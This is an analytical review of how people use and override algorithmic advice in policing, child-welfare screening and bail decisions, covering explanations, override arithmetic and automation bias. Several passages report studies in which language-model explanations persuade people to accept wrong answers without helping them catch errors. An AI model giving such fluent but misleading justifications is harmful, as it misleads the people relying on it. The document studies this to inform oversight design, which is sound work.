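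An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people spot the AI's errors. Suppose it only persuades, raising the chance that people follow the advice by *d* percentage points whether the advice is right or wrong. If the advice is right in a share *p* of yes-or-no cases, accuracy changes by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, or (2*p* − 1)*d*. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, ten points of extra compliance raise accuracy by five points. With one that is right only 40 percent of the time, they lower accuracy by two points. An experiment with a good AI will therefore tend to make explanations look good. People in this study would have done better by following the AI every time, since even the best-performing group got only 66.9 percent right.

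Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's advice based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. People followed the overall advice more when these two agreed, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Crime analysts could make a similar mistake. When they see a high probability with several dark cells beside it, they may treat each cell as separate evidence, although the cells only divide up the estimate that produced the probability.

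Fluent explanations can lead people to rely on an AI when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. Cohen and colleagues tested the effects of the answer and the explanation separately by showing them one after the other to 27 students working on visual puzzles. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8 percent when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The sample is small, but the result agrees with a meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improved performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further. In *‘Just like I thought’*, a separate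 experiment with Dutch officers and a mock predictive system, explanations did not change how much the officers trusted the system.

### Explanations that make checking quick

Fok and Weld argue that explanations still help when they make an answer quicker to check than to work out. In their example of a maze, if a program reports only that a path exists, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. People can then do well even with a program that is often wrong, because they catch its mistakes easily.

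If a route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. To tell which of three exits is closest, the person would need to see the shortest route to each, because a route to only one proves very little. Similarly, for a ranked list of crimes, evidence for the top candidate does not rule out a better one that the tool left out.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and 70 percent of the facts were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third had a written justification from a language model.

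| Help provided | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Written justification | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but these averages imply that people who read the written justifications caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers, compared with roughly three-quarters for people with the full article and 80 percent for people with the passages. They offset this by accepting nearly every correct answer. That makes written justifications a poor choice for work where errors do serious harm, such as checking evidence for a prosecution.

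The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants thought they were reading an independent review. A model told to look for faults might have done better. The passages also had a weakness. On answers that drew together several parts of an article, people using the passages seemed less accurate than people with the whole text, though this difference could be due to chance.

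Other studies also favour links to evidence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations let people see the analysis steps behind a chatbot's claims about data. People judged correct claims to be more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, with citations than with no explanation. When a claim was wrong, citations also worked better than showing people the code, probably because the steps were easier to follow. Citations and code lead to the same evidence, so how easily people can check a claim seems to matter, as well as whether they can check it at all. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or when a bad explanation was visibly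 inconsistent.

A written explanation can sometimes be enough. When Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students verbal logic questions, those who read a language model's reasoning got 72.5 percent right, well above the AI's 60 percent. They corrected 47.5 percent of its errors, compared with 27.5 percent for students who saw only its answers. On the visual puzzles, students with written explanations corrected only 16.2 percent. One likely reason is that students can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but have to translate a description of shapes back into shapes. This cannot fully explain the difference, since explanations written by human experts helped much less on the same logic questions. Each group had only 20 students, and the two tasks used different models.

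*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes to measure this property directly as "error verifiability", which is whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct. It finds that improving error verifiability requires relevant information from outside the model. The behavioural matrix in LATIS is such information. It lets an analyst find a contradiction without first building a table by hand, but it doesn't settle whether two crimes are linked, because different offenders can behave alike.

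Forecasts about people and places are harder to check because the answer doesn't exist yet. A screener cannot look up whether an agency will remove a child within two years, and a patrol officer cannot look up tonight's burglaries. But they can often check the input. A list of the people whose records raised a family's score would let a screener notice that the father on it is in jail, and a list of the recent crimes behind a marked square would let an officer notice that police had already arrested the man who committed them. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), which draws on research with the Dutch police, says that an explanation should ideally give officers grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. For a forecast, those grounds will mostly concern mistakes in the data. If the data are correct and the forecast is still doubtful, the officer will learn more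 from how often similar forecasts have come true than from a more detailed explanation of this one.

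## Override: when rejecting the system's advice improves decisions

An override is an operator's decision to reject, change or disregard the system's advice in a particular case. For example, a sergeant might look at the crime map and send the car somewhere else, or a screener might close a referral that the tool marked for investigation.

Operators can also get around a system without overriding it. A sergeant who never opens the map is ignoring it, even if the patrols happen to match the marked squares. A screener who removes a jailed father from a referral and runs the tool again is correcting an input, and may well follow the new score. An officer who switches off a headset display loses all its later advice, good and bad. An appeal also differs from an override, because the person affected challenges the decision after it is made, often without knowing what the system advised.

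These distinctions can be hard to draw in practice. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work on or around pretrial decisions in the United States. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the court a recommendation. They can formally override the recommendation if they justify this to the court in writing, but they can also influence the score. One risk factor is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the job. A stricter colleague might score the same person as unemployed, and neither choice would be recorded as an override. Riley counts both formal overrides and this influence on scores as overrides. Counting only formal overrides is more useful for measurement, because they leave a record of what the system advised and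 what the operator did instead.

### What a usable override requires

Operators can override a system only if they know, or at least suspect, that something is wrong. An analyst who has never heard of a crime cannot object that a ranked list omits it. Operators also need the authority to decide differently, which the law or an employer may limit. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral if the tool rated any child in it 18 or higher for the risk of removal from home. Operators need enough time as well, since an officer with one second to judge a weapon alert has little chance of rejecting it for a good reason. Finally, the software must accept a different decision before the advice takes effect, for example by letting an operator cancel a patrol assignment before the car arrives.

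Finally, operators must be able to override the system without being punished, and some Allegheny workers worried that they would be. Even without such a threat, a recommendation can make one choice safer for the operator than the other. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks that recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can presumably point to the tool's advice, but only if the tool recommended release.

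### The arithmetic of overriding

Meeting all these conditions makes good overrides possible, but it makes bad ones possible too. To see when overrides help on balance, suppose that the decision is yes or no and that each case has one right answer. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *h* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the operator wrongly rejects. The final decision is right if the system was right and the operator left its answer alone, or if the system was wrong and the operator changed it. Accuracy is therefore:

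*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without overrides, accuracy would be *a*. Overrides change it by (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, so they help only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*.

If a system is right in 90 percent of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors, and an operator who catches 60 percent of them corrects 60. If the operator also rejects 5 percent of the system's 900 right answers, that creates 45 new errors, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. If the operator rejects 10 percent of the right answers, that creates 90 errors, for a net loss of 30. The operator catches the same number of the system's errors in both cases, so an evaluation that counted only those catches would not show the difference.

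In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Reaching that level gets harder as the system improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. The following table shows how many right answers an operator who catches 60 percent of errors can reject before the overrides lower accuracy.

| System accuracy (*a*) | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Break-even number of right answers rejected | Break-even *f* |
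|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 180 of 700 | 25.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60 of 900 | 6.7% |
| 98% | 20 | 12 | 12 of 980 | 1.2% |

With a system that is right 98 percent of the time, an operator who rejects 5 percent of its right answers creates 49 errors to correct 12. The real position is probably worse, because the errors that remain in a very good system may be harder to spot, so *h* is likely to fall as well. (Operators also miss errors through automation bias.)

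An operator can improve on a system without being more accurate than it overall, provided they choose the right cases to override. Someone who overrides only ten cases in 1,000 and is right about eight of them adds a net six correct decisions, even if they would do much worse than the system on the other 990.

### When one error is worse than the other

The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that leaving a child in danger is ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. (The ratio is invented, and people will disagree about the real one.) The operator above corrected 60 errors and created 90. If every override opened a referral that the system would have closed, the operator protected 60 children and caused 90 needless investigations. Counted in units of one needless investigation, the overrides prevented 600 units of harm and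 caused 90. If every override closed a referral that the system would have opened, the operator spared 60 families an investigation but left 90 children in danger, which prevented 60 units of harm and caused 900.

At this ratio, overriding to investigate is worthwhile if it is right more than one time in 11, while overriding to close a case must be right more than ten times in 11. An employer could therefore reasonably set different rules for the two kinds of override. This does not justify investigating whenever staff are in doubt. Allegheny's screeners opened about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the county introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. Under a fixed limit, investigating one referral means closing another, so the override is worthwhile only if the first child is in more danger than the second.

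The formula also assumes that a right prediction leads to a right decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk score estimates what will happen without an intervention, but not whether the intervention would help. Some defendants would commit a crime whether or not a judge required cash bail, and for others bail would make a crime more likely. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may agree with the prediction but think that bail would not prevent the crime.

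### Outcomes that nobody sees

To measure *h* and *f*, researchers need to know which answers were right, but the operator's decision often prevents them from finding out. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. If a screener closes a referral, no investigator visits the home. This is called the selective labels problem, because researchers see outcomes for only some of the decisions, and the decision-maker has chosen which ones. Researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the score does not include.

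Police patrols make it harder to tell whether a crime forecast was right. If officers skip a marked square, the force learns only of the crimes there that somebody reports. If they go, they may discover crimes that nobody would have reported or deter crimes that would have happened. A quiet night in a patrolled square could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol worked.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and judges see a risk score only for those in the first. About the same number in each group would commit a crime if released. If 120 people in the first group are released and commit a crime, compared with 140 in the second, then judges who saw the score must have detained about 20 more people who would have committed one, whatever the unknown total is. The method measures the difference the score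 makes, but not how many mistakes the judges make in total.

Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in Colorado, also help because they cover children whether or not the agency investigated. But they cannot show what would have happened to a particular child if the decision had been different.

Operators may also have aims that are not built into the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, call this the omitted payoff problem. When sentencing, judges usually consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of another crime. If researchers score them only on how well they predict crime, some of their deliberate choices will look like errors.

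### Screeners who caught faulty scores

The best-known evidence for overrides comes from a technical fault. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

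The screeners had often noticed when a displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others. The researchers could not say how many families in the closed referrals needed services.

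Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode the tool by declining to open 34 percent of all the referrals it marked for mandatory investigation, and 43 percent of those it had marked by mistake. The difference is in the right direction but small. At these rates, about 40 percent of the marks would have to be wrong for most overrides to have corrected a wrong mark. That seems unlikely, because most displayed scores were close to the corrected ones.

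This does not show that the overrides were bad. A corrected score is only a prediction about the next two years, and a screener may have a good reason to close a high-scoring referral. The study compares the screeners with a repaired model and does not follow what happened to the children. It gives good evidence that people can notice faulty inputs, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated forecast will be wrong.

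The screeners had several advantages. They heard the allegation and had time to look up the family's records in a system that still had the right data. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers do not know whether newer staff would do as well. The researchers suggest that explanations, which the tool lacked, might have revealed the fault but might also have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

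### Judges who depart from bail advice

The evidence from bail decisions is much less favourable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges rejected 12 percent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

A judge who disagrees with the tool may be bad at predicting behaviour, or may just be stricter or more lenient. To tell these apart, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. On average, misconduct among released defendants (missed court dates and new arrests) was 2.4 percentage points higher under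 the judges' choices. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than random choice would have. The 69 percent figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

These estimates depend on inferring what would have happened if judges had released the people they detained. Cases reached judges more or less by chance, depending on who was on shift, and some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if all such defendants went free. Without this step or any assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

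They estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9 percent of those whom judges did release. Releasing everyone would have raised total misconduct from about 132 to 147 cases per 1,000 defendants. But the 170 additional people released would have accounted for only about 15 cases, so the jailed defendants would have been less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than those the judges released. The margin of error is wide enough to reverse that comparison, but even if the two groups were about equally risky, that would be a poor result for judges, whose job is to tell them apart.

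The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so this was not just luck. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, but they seem to have used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

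*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without it. Judges saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 cases. They made about as many errors with them as without them, and the researchers found no clear sign that the score helped judges tell which recommendations to reject. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect.

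The trial also shows that a simple count of overrides can be misleading. Judges departed from the score's recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases when they saw it, and their decisions differed from it in 30 percent of cases when they did not. They would probably have made most of the overrides without the score, along with many of the decisions that followed its advice.

Judges who did not see the score required cash bail in 25 percent of cases. Following the score alone would have raised that to 36.5 percent, and so imposed bail on more people who did not need it. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too readily, so this finding need not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and tool at the same release rate, which removed the effect of the tool's threshold for recommending bail, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested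 the recommendations without adjusting them. The two courts also used different tools.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied how bad they assumed needless bail to be compared with releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court. For violent crime, the judges were preferable to the score alone if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, the results were inconclusive. The score alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried.

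In Utah, judges departed from the same score in the opposite direction. Imai and colleagues report a randomised trial there of 9,855 cases, which judges decided from written files without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of cases decided without the score, judges required cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. With the score, they did so in 46.1 percent of cases. As a share of release recommendations alone, this fell from about 80 to 72 percent, so judges still rejected most of them. Whether the score improved decisions depends on how much harm one assigns to bail and to new crimes. The more harmful bail is, the stronger the case for showing judges the score, because they were harsher without it.

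The direction of an override also mattered in Georgia, where parole officers can supervise someone more or less strictly than a risk score suggests. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose scores were near a boundary between two supervision levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26 percent of them. Overrides to stricter supervision reduced new arrests, while overrides to lighter supervision had no significant effect. The reduction in arrests is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because stricter supervision might have reduced arrests whomever the officers chose. The finding on lighter supervision may be more useful to a parole service, since lighter supervision saves staff time, but the lack of a significant effect does not rule out some harm.

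Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Researchers know much less about why judges do this. According to the review, Virginia judges who departed from sentencing advice tended to give longer sentences to black defendants, which suggests that bias explains some departures.

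Allegheny's screeners may look better than most bail judges because they had different information available. The screeners could hear the call and check the records, which could expose the errors the fault had produced. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they were trying to beat a forecast whose inputs were mostly right. The studies also used different standards, since one measured screeners against a corrected score and the other measured judges against what defendants did. Still, both results fit the idea that overrides work best when the operator knows a specific, relevant fact that the system lacks.

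### Free override or reasons and review

An employer could let operators override freely, or require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. The case for free override is that any extra step discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose requiring a written reason halves the number of both. In the earlier example, the gain of 15 correct decisions would shrink to 7.5, and the loss of 30 to 15. The requirement helps if overrides were doing harm overall and hurts if they were doing good, unless it discourages bad overrides more than good ones.

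Requiring operators to justify an override might well improve their decisions. A child-welfare screener who knows that the father is in jail can write that down in a few seconds, while one acting on a vague impression has to search for a reason. Evidence from Allegheny County is mildly encouraging. Screeners there needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory screen-in, but they still overrode a third of them, and they overrode the wrong ones more often. However, there was no comparison group that could override without approval, so nobody knows whether the requirement improved their choices.

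Review can also skew overrides in one direction. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval before they could recommend an override to the judge. They recommended overrides in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. Officers may have known more facts that counted against defendants. But cautious reviewers also have good reason to prefer detention, because a release that goes wrong can end up in the news, while nobody finds out when a detained person would have been harmless.

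Public scrutiny seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Elections are a crude form of review, and a supervisor who reads the file might do better. If a formal override takes too much effort, staff may also adjust the inputs instead, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did, which leaves the employer with less information than before.

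The large differences between judges support, in principle, giving free override only to people who are good at it. But Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify each judge's skill, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A police supervisor would have far less data. An officer who is right in 12 of 20 overrides looks better than average, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well one time in four.

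Requiring a short written reason for each override, but no prior approval, is probably the best default. It takes little effort and lets the employer learn from the decision. A second opinion is worth the delay when the override risks the more serious error, such as closing a referral that the tool rates as very dangerous. Officers at a roadside would have to record their reasons afterwards. The employer can then group overrides by reason and compare each group with later outcomes, where it can observe them. It may find that overrides citing "the suspect was in custody that week" are nearly always right, while those citing "has an out-of-state address", which the weaker bail judges relied on too heavily, are right less often. Pooling cases from many operators shows which reasons are reliable much sooner than grading each operator would. If one reason keeps proving right, the developers can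 add the information behind it to the system.

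## Accepting wrong advice: automation bias and selective adherence

When an operator rejects the system's advice, a written reason shows the employer why. Operators seldom have to give a written reason for accepting advice, so mistakes in following bad advice are harder to find. These mistakes take two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an officer arrests someone because software matched the wrong face. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's falling blood pressure because no alert sounded.

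Automation bias can cause both errors, but operators can also make them without being biased. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output was available to the operator. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if they show nothing unusual. The paper also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

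Automation bias can be called weak if the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong if the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway. An employer needs to know which kind its operators show, because displaying the evidence more prominently helps only operators who had not seen it.

### Eighty students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these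 students that the aid could be wrong, but told them that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted the aid each time. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

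Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presents the results as a serious warning about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. Judging by the averages, students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. Whether that would be a net benefit in a real cockpit depends on how serious the twelve events are. The students with the aid scored barely higher than the 88 they would have got by always following it, even though they had perfect instruments and could have scored 100.

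Trained pilots can also accept wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people save effort by using the machine's output in place of their own search. This is especially tempting when errors are rare. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes five minutes and that one recommendation in 50 is wrong. An operator who checks everything spends more than four hours on each error found, even if the checks catch every error. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing, many people would check less. Checking less may be sensible if the errors do little harm, but it is dangerous if an error can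 put an innocent person in jail.

Limited attention is another possible cause, since the students had to keep the joystick moving while they watched everything else. It cannot be the only one, because a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace. A later experiment by Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone, though the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

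People may also believe that the machine is better than they are. In the first experiment, students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors. But the errors could have produced the belief, because a student who doesn't notice an aid's mistakes has no reason to think badly of it. As a group, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which suggests that they were saving effort or attention more than overrating the machine.

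Both explanations may be right in different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Skitka's group, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people obeyed advice that plainly contradicted the information in front of them. Effort and attention seemed to matter more when people had to look for the information. Belief would then mostly explain strong automation bias, while saving effort would mostly explain the weak kind.

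A system's design also affects the risk. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, automation bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. It also tends to be greater when the system does not show its confidence level for each case. A map that directs a car to one square without showing a confidence level has both features.

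### Wrong advice from newer systems

People also accepted many errors in recent experiments with AI advice. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read a language model's justifications accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These errors are less clearly automation bias than those in the flight simulations, because the contrary evidence was in the full article, which a different group received.

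In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted most of the AI's wrong advice, even without explanations. Some of them would have misjudged the same cars without any advice, so the acceptance rate alone does not show how severe the automation bias was. To measure the bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. Skitka's group measured this for missed events by including students who worked without an aid.

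Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced were more likely to follow the system. But experience is not reliable protection, since more experienced pilots in a 1998 study were more likely to miss events the automation had not announced.

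People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make errors, even when it performs better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. An operator who trusts a system too much may therefore trust it too little after one failure.

### Where Dutch officers would intercept a suspect

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Friso Selten and two colleagues tested whether police officers trust advice more when it fits what they already think. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers through four local departments in May 2021. The 124 officers who completed at least one of three written scenarios gave 294 responses in total.

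The vignettes concerned a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose between two locations for intercepting the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location would fit their professional intuition. For example, officers said that cash-machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location that fit their intuition was near the motorway entrance. The other location would stop the robbers from reaching a neighbouring town.

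The system recommended a randomly chosen location and, also at random, either gave a one-sentence explanation or gave none. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, with the following averages.

| Recommended location | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fit intuition | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |
| Fitted intuition | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |

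Officers trusted fitting advice about 0.4 points more (p = 0.003) in an analysis that accounted for the same officer answering several vignettes. Explanations had no significant effect (p = 0.33), and the researchers found no sign that they worked better for one kind of advice than the other. However, the explanations were very simple. One told officers that robbers often flee by motorway, which they already knew, so the result is weak evidence about explanations that contain new information.

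Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view. The results support a milder version of this conclusion. Officers' trust stayed above the scale's midpoint of 4 even when the advice did not fit their own judgement and came without an explanation. The reported effect size also implies that they rated this advice only about one point further from their judgement, on a seven-point scale, than the advice that fit. The experiment therefore shows how officers react to a slightly surprising recommendation, but not how they would react to an absurd one.

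A difference in trust may also have little effect on what officers do. The paper's regression implies that an officer with a trust rating of 4.73 would follow the advice about 56 percent of the time, and one with a rating of 5.26 about 59 percent. The paper does not directly compare how often officers followed the two kinds of advice. A fifth group chose a location without advice, but the researchers left it out because none of their hypotheses required it. Including that group could have helped show whether the advice changed anyone's choice.

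The groups also differed in their general trust in technology. Among officers who got no explanation, those whose advice fitted reported an average of 5.60, compared with 5.03 for those whose advice did not. The researchers suggest that the advice itself may have caused this difference. If it arose by chance, it could account for part of the main result.

More importantly, neither location was known to be right, so the experiment cannot measure how often officers accepted wrong advice (errors of commission) or support the paper's suggestion that officers can correct faulty systems to some extent. The officers were also new to the tool, and Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. An officer who had seen 200 good recommendations might think less carefully about the next one.

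### When agreement is good evidence

The Dutch officers trusted the system more when it agreed with them, which can be reasonable. If an officer and a system each pick the better of two locations 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right in 49 percent of cases and both wrong in 9 percent. When they agree, they are therefore right 84 percent of the time (49 cases out of 58). When they disagree, the system is right only half the time, so the officer should trust it less.

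Selective adherence means following advice when it agrees with what one already believes and discounting it when it does not. It does the most damage when the belief has no value as evidence, as with an ethnic stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) tested this in the Netherlands with predictions about how well teachers would perform. Each prediction conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow it than the second, so the researchers found no automation bias.

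Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but post hoc, and the evidence for selective adherence remains weaker for public officials than for other participants.

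These experiments conflict with the flight simulations less than they seem to, because the two sets of studies made different comparisons. Skitka's group compared people with and without an aid, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. People could rely too much on both sources and still show no automation bias in the second comparison.

### How both errors occur in one workforce

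Within the same police force, some officers can accept nearly all advice while others accept only the advice they like. This depends largely on whether an officer already has an opinion about the case. The table shows the behavior expected under each bias.

| Operator's own view | If the advice is wrong | If the advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet | May accept it to save effort | Accepts it, with little checking |
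| Disagrees with the advice | Has a reason to check, and may catch the error | May reject good advice |
| Agrees with the advice | Has little reason to check | Accepts it with more confidence |

An officer sent to an unfamiliar district may follow the map because they have no other information. A colleague who has worked there for ten years may ignore every square that does not match their experience. If the force looks only at the average acceptance rate, it could conclude that its officers are suitably sceptical, although neither officer is judging the advice on its merits.

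Biased advice is hardest to correct when it matches an officer's prejudice. Suppose the system in the earlier example was trained on past decisions by officers with the same intuition and now repeats their errors exactly. It will always agree with the officer, who may feel 84 percent sure but will still be right only 70 percent of the time. No disagreement will prompt the officer to check the advice, and any explanation will list factors the officer already considers suspicious. A colleague who shares the prejudice will also approve the decision. Any arrests that follow become new data, which can make the original forecast look correct.

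Removing the bias from the system does not solve the problem by itself. Selten and colleagues point out that a fairer system's advice would conflict with a biased officer's judgement, so the officer may reject it. A police force that counted overrides would then record many more for the fair system than for the biased one.

### A face match and five months in jail

In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face-recognition software had selected her from billions of photographs collected from the internet. Lipps spent more than five months in jails in the two states, according to *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026), which draws on reports by the New York Times and CNN. She had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and a judge dismissed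 the charges on 24 December.

Searching so many photographs makes a false match likely unless the software is extraordinarily accurate. At a hypothetical error rate of one false match per million faces, a search of a billion faces would produce about 1,000 false matches. The software chose this person because she resembles the suspect, so an officer who then compares the two faces is not making an independent check. Useful corroboration has to come from other evidence, such as bank records, phone records or an alibi. The software's maker had stated that police must corroborate a match independently.

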